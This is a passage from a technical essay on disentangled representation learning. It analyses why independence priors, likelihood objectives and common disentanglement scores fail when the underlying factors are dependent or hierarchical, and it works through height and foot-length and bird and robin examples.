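| | difference | 0.32 | −0.32 | |
| Residual | height | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| | residual | 0 | 0.6 | |

The sum is a single "size" latent, which is what Träuble and colleagues suspect a learner will find.

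Among all rotations of the two scaled factors, the correct code has the *highest* total correlation. If one turns the pair by an angle $\theta$, the total correlation is

$$TC(\theta) = \tfrac12 \log_2 \frac{1-\rho^2\sin^2 2\theta}{1-\rho^2}$$

This is 0.74 bits at zero degrees, 0.68 bits at 10 degrees and zero at 45 degrees, where the rotated pair is the sum and the difference.

The sum-and-difference code and the residual code both have independent latents, so an independence penalty does not favor either one, but the noise in a VAE's encoder does. Suppose that the two factors change the image by equal amounts and in perpendicular directions. In the low-noise approximation that Rolínek and colleagues use, the residual code needs a KL term 0.36 bits larger than the sum-and-difference code to reach the same reconstruction error, and the correct code needs one 0.74 bits larger, so a VAE would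 do best with the sum-and-difference code.

### A theorem about likelihood

Träuble and colleagues state the argument as a theorem, Proposition 1. The true factors $c$ have a dependent distribution $p^*(c)$, and images come from $p^*(x \mid c)$. The model has a factorised prior $p(z)$. They assume that a smooth one-to-one map $f^*$, with a smooth inverse, turns $p^*(c)$ into $p(z)$. In their definition, a representation is disentangled if each latent changes with only one factor, so that the matrix of partial derivatives (the Jacobian) is diagonal after reordering. They conclude that the model can reach the best possible likelihood if and only if its representation is entangled.

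The proof goes as follows:

1. Training gives a map $f_\theta$ from factors to latents. Read backwards, it turns the prior into a distribution over factors, $p_\theta(c) = p(f_\theta(c))\,|\det \nabla f_\theta(c)|$.
2. Träuble and colleagues assume that the learned decoder first undoes $f_\theta$ and then draws an image from the true $p^*(x \mid c)$. The model can then only be wrong about the distribution of the factors. They derive $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^*(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x)) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^*(c)\,\|\,p_\theta(c))$, where the left side is the shortfall in expected log-likelihood.
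3. If the representation is disentangled, the determinant is a product of terms that each involve one factor, so $p_\theta(c)$ factorises. But $p^*(c)$ does not, so the two differ and the shortfall is positive.
4. If the representation may be entangled, one can choose $f_\theta = f^*$, and the shortfall is zero.

The equation in step 2 needs an assumption that the proposition leaves out. In general, the divergence between the factor distributions equals the divergence between the image distributions plus a non-negative term, which measures how differently the two models infer the factors from an image. That term is zero if every image reveals its factors. If images are ambiguous, a disentangled model may lose less than the proof suggests, or nothing. For example, if the photographs are so blurred that one can see a bird but never its species, a model with independent "bird" and "robin" latents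 can match them perfectly. The conclusion still holds as long as different distributions of factors always produce different distributions of images, which is a reasonable assumption for clear pictures of visible attributes.

The two directions of the "if and only if" also differ in strength. Steps 1 to 3 show that no disentangled model reaches the optimum, but step 4 shows only that *some* entangled model does. Many entangled models do not. For example, the code that rotates height and foot length by 10 degrees is entangled and still falls 0.68 bits short of the optimum. The result therefore gives no reason to expect entanglement by itself to raise the likelihood.

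The assumption of a smooth map matters most for hierarchies. It is usually harmless for continuous factors with a smooth, positive density, and in the Gaussian example the residual code is such a map. It fails for "bird" and "robin", because no one-to-one map takes three states to four. It also fails for gated continuous factors. In Ross and Doshi-Velez's Spaceshapes, a ship with a jet needs four continuous dimensions and a ship without one needs three, but the prior has a fixed number of dimensions. Strictly, the assumption also fails for the datasets in Träuble and colleagues' experiments, because their factors take values on a grid.

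The argument does not need the map. If the prior is factorised and each generated factor depends only on its own latent, the generated factors are independent, whether they are discrete, continuous or gated. Their joint distribution is therefore wrong, because the true factors are dependent. In the bird example, such a model with the correct marginal frequencies would generate some robins that are not birds.

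The other direction requires a rival that always exists, which a result from information theory provides. Li and El Gamal (2017), in *Strong Functional Representation Lemma and Applications to Coding Theorems*, start from the known lemma that for any variables $X$ and $Y$, there is a $Z$ independent of $X$ such that $Y$ is a function of $X$ and $Z$. If both have finitely many values, one can construct $Z$ by drawing a value of $Y$ in advance for every possible value of $X$, each from the conditional distribution of $Y$ given that value. $Z$ is the whole list, which does not depend on the actual value of $X$, and the function looks up the entry for that value.

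For "bird" and "robin", $Z$ lists the value of "robin" under each value of "bird". The entry under "no bird" is always "not a robin" and the entry under "bird" is a coin toss, so $Z$ is the "kind" latent. An image determines only one entry, so the encoder has to fill in the rest at random. Discrete and gated children therefore also have an entangled optimum, provided the encoder can add the right noise.

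This argument concerns the best possible value of the objective. A real VAE maximises a lower bound with networks of limited flexibility, whose biases may matter more than a difference of 0.3 bits. Träuble and colleagues therefore say only that such methods might have a bias against disentanglement, and they trained thousands of models to find out how far other biases offset it.

### Why labels may not be enough

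One might expect labels to solve the problem, since they show the model which latent should follow which factor. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Weakly Supervised Disentangled Generative Causal Representation Learning*, prove that with a factorised prior this need not happen. They minimise

$$L = L_{\text{gen}} + \lambda L_{\text{sup}}$$

The first term is the negative of the VAE's lower bound, up to a constant, and is zero when the encoder and decoder agree perfectly. The second term measures how far each latent is from its factor's label, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

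Take any disentangled encoder and call its label loss $b^*$. Its latents are dependent and the prior is factorised, so no decoder can bring $L_{\text{gen}}$ down to zero. Let $a > 0$ be the lowest value that a decoder can reach. Now consider the models with $L_{\text{gen}} = 0$, which must all be entangled, and let $b$ be the lowest label loss among them. The best of these beats the disentangled encoder whenever

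$$\lambda (b - b^*) < a$$

If the entangled model fits the labels at least as well, it wins for every $\lambda$. Otherwise it wins when $\lambda$ is below $a/(b-b^*)$.

Shen and colleagues compare this with Proposition 1, which appeared at about the same time. Both results describe the same failure, but theirs applies directly to an objective that people train with, while Proposition 1 is about maximum likelihood. Their factors are also continuous, so "young" is the probability that a person is young given the image.

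In the Gaussian example, suppose that the labels give height and foot length exactly and that the label loss is the squared error. The disentangled encoder that copies them has $b^* = 0$ and $a \approx 0.51$ nats, the same 0.74 bits as before. Each latent in the closest independent code correlates at 0.89 with its own factor, which gives a label loss of $b \approx 0.42$. This entangled code therefore has the lower total loss for any $\lambda$ below a threshold of about 1.2.

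Above the threshold the proposition does not say what wins, and in this example the exactly disentangled encoder never does. Starting from the correct code, a small amount of mixing lowers $L_{\text{gen}}$ in proportion to the amount, while the label loss rises only with its square. Some mixing is always worth it. At $\lambda = 5$, the weight in Shen and colleagues' experiments, the best linear encoder has

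$$z_1 \approx 1.11\,c_1 - 0.15\,c_2$$

and the mirror image for $z_2$. Each latent then correlates with its own factor at more than 0.99, so for most purposes the remaining entanglement is small. Strong supervision can overrule the prior to a useful degree here, at least with perfect labels for every image. Shen and colleagues warn that nobody can estimate the threshold in a real application, and that too large a $\lambda$ makes the generative model hard to train. They change the prior instead, to one that contains a causal graph.

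### The reply: a child is its parent plus noise

The lemma used to construct the rival code also provides the best defence of independence. If we can always write a child as a function of its parent and some independent noise, then a model with independent latents may still represent the world correctly. Its latents may encode the parent and the noise, while its decoder encodes the relation between parent and child.

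Causal modelling gives this reply a principled basis. In a structural causal model, each variable is a function of its direct causes and its own noise term. *Structure by Architecture* (2020) points out that the noise terms, not the causal variables, should be independent in such a model. A decoder can then act as the causal mechanisms, computing parents before children. *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms* (2018) likewise defines a disentangled causal process by its independent noise terms, and notes that the factors themselves can be dependent.

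Some residual latents are natural quantities. *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem?* (2020) gives a continuous version of the lemma, which replaces $Y$ with its position in the conditional distribution given $X$. For foot length, this position is a person's percentile among people of the same height. The percentile is uniformly distributed at every height, so it is independent of height, and height and percentile together determine foot length.

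The noise-filled code is also better for someone who only wants to generate valid images, because every combination of its latents gives a possible image. In the correct code, flipping one latent can produce a robin that is not a bird. In the noise-filled code, switching off "bird" for a robin removes the bird, and "kind" then has no effect.

This representation is worse for someone who wants to read the latents. The "kind" latent is on in half of all images, and only half of those contain a robin. It carries 0.311 of the 0.811 bits of information about "robin", so a user has to check "bird" as well. In the Gaussian example, the residual accounts for 36% of the variance in foot length, so a tall person and a short person with the same residual can have feet of very different lengths. The latent no longer represents the child attribute by itself, and the representation is entangled by the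 definition used here.

The residual also depends on the population. Suppose someone trains the residual code on data where height and foot length have a correlation of 0.8, then applies it to people for whom the two are independent. The encoder still subtracts $0.8\,c_1$, so its latents now have a correlation of about −0.62. Latents that copied height and foot length would keep their meaning and become independent.

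Whether this counts against the residual depends on where the correlation comes from. If height influences foot length through a stable mechanism, the noise in that mechanism stays independent even when a new population is taller. If the correlation comes from a shared cause such as age, and the new data hold age fixed, the residual describes a relation that no longer holds. The lemma does not distinguish these cases, because it guarantees only that some independent $Z$ exists, not that $Z$ is the noise in a real mechanism. Even a causal model only assumes that the noise terms are independent. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) calls this assumption a modelling approximation or a "convenient fiction" for the real world, since unobserved common causes are everywhere.

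Making the latents independent can also prevent a method from discovering the hierarchy. *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders* (2025) considers a child $s_2 = h_2(s_1) + n_2$, where $s_1$ is the parent and $n_2$ is independent noise. If the encoder learns $z_1 = s_1$ and $z_2 = s_2 - h_2(s_1)$, then $z_2$ is just $n_2$. The decoder can recover $s_2$ by adding $h_2(z_1)$ to $z_2$, so the dependence is now in the decoder. A method that looks for a causal graph among these latents finds two unconnected variables, although the true graph has an arrow from parent to child.

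Independence also does not determine which factor is the parent. One can keep foot length and store the residual of height, and those latents are independent too. In the bird example, one latent can mean "robin" and the other "some other bird rather than no bird". For a robin, the encoder turns the second latent on at random with probability one third. These latents are independent and together store the same 1.5 bits, but neither stands for "bird".

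With Gaussian noise the ambiguity is wider still. *Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Purely Observational Data* (2024) takes two independent Gaussian noise terms with variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ and forms two mixtures of them, with weights $a_1, a_2$ and $b_1, b_2$. The mixtures are independent whenever

$$a_1 b_1 \sigma_1^2 + a_2 b_2 \sigma_2^2 = 0$$

The sum-and-difference code is such a mixture because it is the residual code rotated by about 18 degrees, with one sign reversed. A model may therefore reach perfect independence without recovering either the factors or the noise behind them. The reply shows that independent latents can legitimately describe dependent factors, but an independence objective does not guarantee that a model will learn that description.

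### Dependence by construction and by choice of coding

Some dependence disappears when one describes the same facts differently. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) uses the example of a ball on a field, whose position can be given as two Cartesian coordinates or as a distance and an angle. Suppose the ball is equally likely to be anywhere on the field. If the field is rectangular, the Cartesian coordinates are independent. If it is round, the distance from the centre and the angle are independent, but the Cartesian coordinates are not. Both descriptions give the same position, so it would be odd to call either one wrong because of the shape of the field.

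Gated children can also be represented in more than one way. Ross and Doshi-Velez note that in Spaceshapes one could "merge up" a moon's phase, a star's sharpness and a ship's angle into a single variable whose effect changes with the shape. The merged variable is independent of shape if its values have the same distribution for every shape. One could also "push down" horizontal and vertical position, giving each shape its own copy. Ross and Doshi-Velez regard these arrangements as nearly the same for a user, who would mainly notice that some slider labels change with the shape, and they design their main scores to ignore the difference.

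When a parent factor influences its child, the child's offset from the parent is often a reasonable substitute for the child. In Boxhead, for example, a latent that encodes the offset between a small square's hue and the parent hue would be independent of the parent, at least before rounding. But someone who wants to know whether a square is red needs the hue itself.

Other dependence follows from the choice of factors. Every robin is a bird, so by the inequality that opened the argument, two independent latents cannot determine "bird" and "robin" separately, one factor each. Similarly, any two of a picture's average brightness and the brightness of each half determine the third, so no recoding can give each of the three its own latent and make all the latents independent. The only way to remove such dependence is to drop a factor or replace it with another, such as "kind of bird" for "robin".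 Whether that is acceptable depends on what someone wants to read or change. Interpretability often requires the original factors, because people want to know whether an image shows a robin.

Simon and colleagues define a concept by its effect on the image, not by the statistics of the data. A small change in one concept must move the image at right angles to a small change in any other. Hair length and gender can therefore be separate concepts even though they are dependent. In the Gaussian example, if height and foot length change the image at right angles, the correct code meets this condition but the residual code does not, because changing height in the residual code also changes foot length. However, if the two effects are linear and equally strong, the sum-and-difference code also meets it, so the condition alone does not identify the factors. Simon and colleagues' proof that dependent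 factors can be recovered adds further conditions, including that every combination of factor values is possible, which "bird" and "robin" violate.

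## What unlabelled data can and cannot identify

Unlabelled data can fail to identify the correct latents even when the factors are independent, so dependence between factors may not be the most basic problem. Latents are identifiable if the distribution of the observed data determines them, up to harmless changes such as reordering. If very different sets of latents produce the same distribution, no amount of unlabelled data can show which set is correct.

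### Infinitely many equally good answers

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this happens whenever the factors are independent and continuous. Their Theorem 1 takes two or more factors with a density $p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$. There are then infinitely many one-to-one functions $f$ such that $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$, although every component of $f(z)$ changes with every factor:

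$$\frac{\partial f_i(u)}{\partial u_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{almost everywhere, for all } i \text{ and } j$$

The proof builds such a function in four steps:

1. Replace each factor with its percentile, $g_i(v) = P(z_i \le v_i)$. The results are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Turn each percentile into the value that a standard Gaussian has at that percentile. Call this map $h$. The results are independent standard Gaussians.
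3. Multiply them by an orthogonal matrix $A$ (a rotation or reflection) that has no zero entries. The results are still independent standard Gaussians, but each one now mixes all the factors.
4. Undo step 2 and then step 1, which restores the original distributions.

The full map is $f(u) = g^{-1}(h^{-1}(A\,h(g(u))))$. For example, suppose two factors are uniform between 0 and 1 and have values 0.9 and 0.5. The corresponding Gaussian values are 1.28 and 0. A 45-degree rotation turns these into 0.91 and 0.91, and mapping back gives new latents of 0.82 and 0.82. If the first factor falls to 0.5, both new latents fall to 0.5.

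The construction maps the factors to Gaussians before rotating them, because rotating uniform factors directly would make them dependent. This makes $f$ nonlinear, but a neural network can represent it.

We can build a second model of the same images whose decoder applies $f^{-1}$ to the latents and then applies the first decoder. Both models have a factorised prior and generate the same images with the same probabilities. A representation that is disentangled with respect to one model's latents is entangled with respect to the other's. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) adds that infinite data would not help, whereas some supervised classifiers become reliable with enough data.

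Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen obtained similar results for nonlinear ICA in 1999. According to Locatello and colleagues, Theorem 1 mainly adds an explicit construction of latents that are completely entangled with the true ones. The conclusion is still standard. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026), for example, describes both nonlinear ICA and unsupervised disentanglement as generally unidentifiable without additional structure.

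The theorem is about arbitrary models and data, so it does not rule out success on a particular dataset. Locatello and colleagues conclude that success needs a model with an inductive bias, which is a preference for some solutions that does not come from the data, and a dataset for which the preferred solutions happen to be the true ones.

### The same problem with two bits

Theorem 1 requires densities, so it does not cover latents that are simply on or off, but the same ambiguity exists there. Take the noise-filled code for the bird images, with its two independent fair bits "bird" and "kind". Replace the first bit with its exclusive-or with the second, which is on when exactly one of the two is on:

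| Image | "Bird" and "kind" | Exclusive-or and "kind" |
|---|---|---|
| Robin | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Other bird | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| No bird | 0, 0 or 0, 1 | 0, 0 or 1, 1 |

The new bits are also independent and fair. The decoder can recover "bird" by taking their exclusive-or, so the model generates exactly the same images. But neither new bit alone carries any information about whether there is a bird. There is a bird exactly when the two bits differ.

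A standard VAE could favour the noise-filled code over the exclusive-or code, but this preference would come entirely from the form of its encoder, not from the data. For an image with no bird, the exclusive-or code needs two random bits that are always equal. The standard encoder makes the latents independent for each image, so it cannot produce such a pair and must use only one of the two combinations. This raises the KL term for that image from 1 bit to 2, and the average across images from 1.5 bits to 2. The preference for orthogonal directions that Rolínek and colleagues found also comes from the form of the encoder.

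### More than 12,000 trained models

Locatello and colleagues also tested how well such biases work in practice. They trained six methods, including β-VAE and the two variants of DIP-VAE, on seven datasets, with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds each, for a total of 12,600 combinations. All models had the same network architecture and ten latents. Three of the datasets were variants of dSprites with random colours, noisy backgrounds or backgrounds from Munch's *The Scream*.

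When each model's disentanglement score was predicted from its settings, the choice of objective explained 37% of the variance on average. The objective and the penalty strength together explained 59%. The rest came from the random seed, so a model with worse settings could score higher because of its seed. These percentages depend on the settings included, and a wider range of penalty strengths could have changed them.

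This much variation matters more because good runs are hard to recognise without labels. Computing the scores requires labels, and the quantities that don't require them, such as the reconstruction error, the lower bound and the total correlation, showed no clear pattern of agreement with the scores.

Another option is to find good settings on a labelled dataset and transfer them to a new one. Locatello and colleagues compared models chosen this way with models chosen at random. When both the dataset and the metric changed, the transferred settings did at least as well in 54.9% of trials, which is barely better than chance because ties counted as successes. The figure was 59.3% when the dataset changed but the metric stayed the same, and 80.7% when only the seed changed. The settings therefore do matter, but how well they work on one dataset is a poor predictor of how well they work on another.

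These results are consistent with Theorem 1 but do not confirm it. Different seeds may have led to different but equally good solutions, as the theorem allows, or some runs may have got stuck at worse ones. The study does show that these methods can be unreliable even when the factors are independent, because they were unreliable on full grids such as dSprites.

### A tie and a loss

If the factors are independent, the correct representation is optimal, but so are infinitely many entangled ones. Under the assumptions of their Proposition 1, Träuble and colleagues show that the correct representation is not an optimum of the factorised model when the factors are dependent.

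When the factors are independent, the correct code ties with other optimal codes on the objective, so even a slight inductive bias towards it is enough to break the tie. When the factors are dependent, the correct code scores worse than the optimum, and the bias must outweigh this loss, which grows with $\beta$. Better optimisation does not help a model choose between the tied codes in the independent case, and in the dependent case it can move the model away from the correct code.

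Dropping the independence assumption to fix the second failure removes the penalty on the correct code, but it also removes a constraint on the wrong ones. In the earlier example, height and foot length have a correlation of 0.8. Under a standard Gaussian prior, the linear codes that fit perfectly differ only by a rotation or reflection, so apart from reflections there is one free angle. If the model can learn any correlation between its latents, each latent can follow its own direction, which gives two free angles. The set of optimal codes now includes the correct one, but it is also larger.

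Even knowing the exact dependence between the factors would not be enough. Keep height as $c_1$ and replace foot length $c_2$ with

$$z_2 = 1.6\,c_1 - c_2$$

The latent $z_2$ has variance $1.6^2 + 1 - 2 \cdot 1.6 \cdot 0.8 = 1$, and its covariance with height is $1.6 - 0.8 = 0.8$, so the pair $(c_1, z_2)$ has the same joint distribution as height and foot length. A model whose prior is the true distribution of the factors therefore cannot exclude this code. But someone whose feet are long for their height gets a low $z_2$, and the correlation between $z_2$ and foot length across the population is only 0.28.

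Locatello and colleagues say in a footnote that Theorem 1 covers only factorised priors, and that they expect a similar result for other priors. The longer version of their study repeats this expectation without proving it. The Gaussian example confirms the expected result for one pair of factors, but in a weaker form, because one of its two latents is still correct.

The bird images have the same problem. A model could give each of the three kinds of image its own combination of two bits and learn how probable each combination is. Apart from reordering the bits or swapping on and off, there are three such codes: "bird" with "robin", "bird" with "other bird", and "robin" with "other bird". All three fit the data perfectly. The first two have identical probability tables because robins and other birds are equally common, so specifying that one latent is the parent of the other would not determine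 which child the model should learn.

### What a hierarchy must leave in the data

Theorems that identify hierarchies add assumptions about how the latents affect the observations, and such assumptions are unavoidable for the upper levels. Lee and Gu (2025), in *On Theoretical Identifiability of Discrete Latent Causal Graphical Models*, point out that if a latent affects the data only through other latents, one can remove it without changing the likelihood. For example, if "animal" affects images only through "bird" and "dog", a model can drop "animal" and learn the joint distribution of "bird" and "dog" directly.

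Gu and Xu (2019), in *Identifiability of Hierarchical Latent Attribute Models*, deal with gating itself. Their main application is exams. The latents are skills that a student has or lacks, and some skills are prerequisites for others, so certain combinations never occur. The observations are right or wrong answers. A student with all the skills that a question requires answers correctly except for occasional slips, and any other student can only guess. The number of skills is known, but the hierarchy and the skills that each question requires may be unknown. Gu and Xu's theorem has three conditions:

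- For every skill, there is a question that requires it and nothing else, except perhaps its prerequisites.
- At least three questions require each skill, without counting those that also require a more advanced skill built on it.
- Set aside one question per skill from the first condition and count prerequisites as required. No two skills may then have the same list of remaining questions.

Under these conditions, the answers identify which questions each type of student should get right, the rates of slips and guesses, and the share of each type in the population, but not the hierarchy. To identify the hierarchy, the analyst also has to know that each skill has a question that requires only that skill, without even its prerequisites.

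The noise-filled code is the reason for this extra requirement. Suppose three noisy detectors respond to birds and three respond to robins. One explanation is a hierarchy of "bird" and "robin". Another has no hierarchy, and its robin detectors require both "bird" and a coin toss, "kind". Both explanations predict the same responses. But if we know that some detector requires only the second latent, that latent cannot be "kind", because the detector would then respond to some images with no bird.

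It is also impossible to tell whether a question requires only an advanced skill or its prerequisite as well, because every student with the advanced skill has the prerequisite. This ambiguity does little harm, because both descriptions predict the same answers.

The conditions are realistic for exams. Gu and Xu check them on an English grammar test with 28 questions and three skills. An earlier analysis of 2,922 test-takers had found evidence that the skills form a chain, which leaves four of the eight possible combinations of skills. Images fit the conditions much less well, because pixels are not yes-or-no answers and nobody knows in advance how many factors there are.

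### Continuous and nonlinear hierarchies

Kong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of Nonlinear Latent Hierarchical Models*, allow continuous variables and nonlinear relations. Each variable is a function of its parents and its own independent noise, and the observed variables are at the bottom of the graph. The theorem assumes that:

- every latent has at least two pure children, meaning variables that have no other parent;
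- no variable influences a sibling, directly or through other variables;
- the functions are differentiable, and the observed variables together determine every latent and every noise term;
- each latent's influence varies enough over its range, and every dimension of a latent affects each of its children.

The method works upwards from the data. It learns what one observed variable has in common with all the others, which under these assumptions is the information in that variable's parents. It merges duplicate results and splits those that combine several parents. Once it has found all the children of a latent, it can treat that latent as observed and move to the next level.

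This recovers the whole graph, including the direction of every arrow, and each latent up to an invertible function. If a latent is a single number, that function only rescales it one-to-one, so it stays disentangled from the other latents. But the theorem also allows a latent to be a vector, and the function may then mix the vector's components, such as height and foot length in a vector called "body size". Kong and colleagues note that separating the components generally requires further assumptions.

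In another experiment, on a personality test with six questions for each of five traits, the method grouped questions about the same trait together but left some out. Questionnaires suit the theorem well because people write several questions to measure a single trait, whereas a pixel rarely depends on only one factor.

The assumption about siblings can fail in simple hierarchies too. If "bird" and its child "robin" both affect the appearance of the same patch of wing, then "robin" and the patch are siblings, and "robin" influences the patch. Kong and colleagues can handle some of these triangles, but describe them as a serious obstacle in general.

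Their third assumption is also demanding, since noise or blur can hide a latent's exact value. In *Differentiable Causal Discovery For Latent Hierarchical Causal Models*, Prashant, Ng and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption but recover only the graph, up to the names of the latents. They still assume that each latent has two pure children and that every path from a given latent down to the data has the same length. Their method predicts one group of observed variables from another and counts the independent directions in which the prediction can vary. Under their conditions, if this count is smaller than the number of variables in each group, it equals the smallest number of latents that separates the two groups.

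### Identifying single latents

Several results since 2025 identify each latent separately, but most use more than unlabelled images. *Beyond the Black Box* identifies individual continuous visual concepts at every level of a hierarchy, starting from the text that accompanies each image. The text must change the top-level concepts in sufficiently different ways. Once identified, those concepts play the text's role for the level below. The connections between levels must also be sparse enough that each concept has its own pattern of links. If "Knight" and "Horse" always occur together, the model learns them as one concept.

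*Learning by Analogy* (2025) likewise uses text descriptions and works from the top down. *Towards Identifiability of Hierarchical Temporal Causal Representation Learning* (2025) uses time series, where the previous time step supplies some of the variation. For text alone, *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) proves that discrete concepts at every level are identifiable up to a relabelling of their values. The proof involves finding which observed variables belong to the same latent, recovering that latent's values, and repeating this one level up.

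*Beyond ICA* (Wu, 2026) gives an identifiability result that requires neither labels nor independent latents. It assumes that the latents come from a mixture of Gaussians and that the decoder is piecewise affine (linear plus a constant on each of several regions), as in many neural networks. One condition is that no affine change of the latents maps the mixture onto itself. A single Gaussian violates this condition. For example, replacing foot length with $1.6\,c_1 - c_2$ leaves its distribution unchanged. If the population included a second Gaussian group, the same replacement would usually alter the overall distribution.

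Wu's main theorems recover the latent distribution and the decoder up to one affine map for the whole latent space. This result is much stronger than Theorem 1 would allow for arbitrary decoders, but the affine map can still turn height and foot length into their sum and difference. To identify them separately, Wu has to assume the latents are independent within each group. The theorems also require as many latents as observed dimensions, whereas image models normally have far fewer latents than pixels.

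### Combinations that never occur

Most of these theorems do not cover strict gating. *Learning Discrete Concepts in Latent Hierarchical Models* (Kong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies a setting close to the bird example, in which discrete concepts underlie continuous images. If the image determines all the latents, different combinations of concepts produce sets of images that do not overlap. A learner can therefore recover the combination first and then split it into single concepts, up to reordering and relabelling. But the splitting step assumes that every combination has positive probability, and strict gating rules some combinations out, such as a robin that is not a bird.

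The same step requires that the observed variables one concept affects are never a subset of those another concept affects. A child concept may easily violate this condition, for example if "robin" changes only the colour of the breast and "bird" changes the whole outline, including the breast.

Lee and Gu also assume that all combinations of their binary latents can occur, but they allow any pattern of dependence between latents that affect the data directly, and they do not need pure children. They prove that the data identify the latents and their joint distribution, but only those arrows that the pattern of conditional independence determines. With just two dependent latents, the data would identify both factors but not which one is the parent, because either direction of influence can produce the same distribution.

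Gating is a problem for the continuous theorems as well. The 2023 theorem of Kong and colleagues requires the image to determine every noise term, but if a star has no phase, its image contains no trace of the noise that would have set a moon's phase. Wu requires every latent to vary within every group, which rules out recording an absent child as zero. Gu and Xu allow some combinations of latents to be forbidden, but they require a known number of binary latents and strict rules for how these produce the observations.

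## Why common disentanglement scores mislead on dependent factors

Researchers test a disentanglement method by running it on data with known factors and scoring the latents it learns. Most of the usual scores fall when a latent carries information about a second factor. That is reasonable if the factors are independent, because such information can then only come from mixing. If the factors are dependent, a latent that correctly captures one factor also carries information about another. Even a perfect representation is therefore penalized, and a low score does not show whether the problem is in the model or the score.

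Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Disentanglement*, sort the scores into three families: those that hold a factor fixed and examine the latents, those that train predictors, and those that estimate mutual information. They note that all these scores assume independent factors, which real data rarely provide.

### Holding one factor fixed

The BetaVAE score, from the β-VAE paper, uses pairs of images in which one factor is fixed. A linear classifier predicts which factor was fixed from the differences between the paired images' latents. Locatello and colleagues average these differences over 64 pairs. A latent that copies the fixed factor has an average difference of zero.

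This score can be too generous even when the factors are independent. Kim and Mnih explain that if a model captures every factor but one, the classifier can still identify the missing factor, because none of the differences is zero when that factor is fixed. Carbonneau and colleagues also found that a representation scored perfectly even though every latent mixed two factors equally. Kim and Mnih's FactorVAE score fixes a factor, picks the latent that then varies least relative to its variance in the whole dataset, and predicts the factor that most often goes with that latent.

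Both scores need the other factors to vary freely, which a hierarchy does not allow. To test the "robin" latent, one would fix "robin" as true and vary "bird", but there are no images of robins that are not birds. The obvious substitute is to sample from existing images, but if "robin" is fixed as true, every image shows a bird and both latents stay constant. The same happens if "bird" is fixed as false. In these two cases, one cannot tell from the latents which factor was fixed.

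Two of the four choices of factor and value are ambiguous. If the program makes each choice equally often, the best classifier is right three quarters of the time. A perfect representation therefore scores 0.75, while guessing scores 0.5.

### Comparing what the latents reveal

The mutual information gap, or MIG, does not need to fix any factor. Chen and colleagues measure the mutual information between each factor $v_k$ and each latent, subtract the second-highest value from the highest, and divide by the factor's entropy. With $K$ factors, and $j_k$ as the latent that is most informative about $v_k$,

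$$\text{MIG} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{I(z_{j_k};v_k)-\max_{j\neq j_k} I(z_j;v_k)}{H(v_k)}$$

Some scores measure how much information each latent carries about a factor, and use the gap between the top two values instead of just the highest. This is meant to catch a rotation that spreads the factor over several latents, or a second latent that repeats the first. But the second latent may also be informative because it correctly encodes a different factor that is statistically dependent on this one.

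In the bird example, the "bird" latent has 1 bit of information about "bird", and the "robin" latent has 0.311 bits. For "robin", the two values are 0.811 and 0.311 bits. The gaps are

$$\frac{1-0.311}{1}\approx 0.69, \qquad \frac{0.811-0.311}{0.811}\approx 0.62$$

The mean is about 0.65, although the representation is perfect and should score 1.

MIG can also rank models incorrectly. Suppose a model keeps the "bird" latent and leaves the other latent unused. The gap for "bird" rises to 1, since no other latent carries information about it. The gap for "robin" is $0.311/0.811 \approx 0.38$, because the "bird" latent still carries some information about "robin". The mean is 0.69, so the model's MIG improves even though it no longer distinguishes robins from other birds.

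Three other scores are common:

- SAP (separated attribute predictability) also uses a gap. For each factor, it compares how accurately the two best latents predict that factor on their own.
- Modularity starts from the latent. It finds the factor that the latent is most informative about, divides the latent's information about every other factor by that maximum, and subtracts the mean square of these ratios from 1.
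- DCI disentanglement trains a predictor for each factor from all the latents together and records how important each latent was. A latent that matters for only one factor scores 1, and a latent that matters equally for all factors scores 0. The average gives more weight to latents with more total importance.

The table gives the scores for three representations of the bird images. The first is correct, the second has only the "bird" latent, and the third has a single latent with three values: robin, other bird and no bird. The calculations assume unlimited data and leave unused latents out of the averages. For SAP, the classifier always predicts the more likely value.

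| Score | Correct | Only "bird" | Merged into one latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE score | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| MIG | 0.65 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| SAP | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Modularity | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.34 |
| DCI (boosted trees) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Only the FactorVAE score and DCI rank the correct representation first. Some errors in the table don't come from dependence. MIG would also give a merged latent a score of 1 if the factors were independent, because it doesn't measure whether one latent encodes two factors.

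The scores often agree when the factors are independent. Locatello and colleagues found that all the scores except modularity were strongly rank-correlated on dSprites and two of its variants, and more mildly correlated on the other datasets. This agreement is weak evidence that the scores are reliable on hierarchical factors, where they can fail in different ways.

DCI does well here because its predictor is given all the latents at once. The "robin" latent contains information about "bird", but that information is redundant when the predictor also has the "bird" latent. This result depends on the predictor, however. The boosted trees in the table choose each split from all the latents. If we instead use a random forest in which each split can use only one randomly chosen latent, half of the trees start with the wrong latent. That latent gets a third of the importance in those trees and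 a sixth overall. The DCI of the correct representation falls to 0.35, although the same forest would give 1 if the factors were independent. Carbonneau and colleagues recommend DCI with a random forest as the best all-round score, but their controlled tests used only independent factors.

### Minimal and sufficient latents

Almudévar and Ortega rebuilt the definition so that dependence between factors does no harm. Let $Y_i$ be a factor, $Z_j$ the latent meant to represent it, and $X$ the image. To the conditional requirement described earlier, listed first here, they add three more:

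1. Once $Y_i$ is known, $Z_j$ gives no information about the other factors.
2. Once $Y_i$ is known, $Z_j$ gives no information about nuisances, which are irrelevant features such as shadows.
3. Once $Z_j$ is known, the other latents add nothing about $Y_i$.
4. Once all the latents are known, the image adds nothing about $Y_i$.

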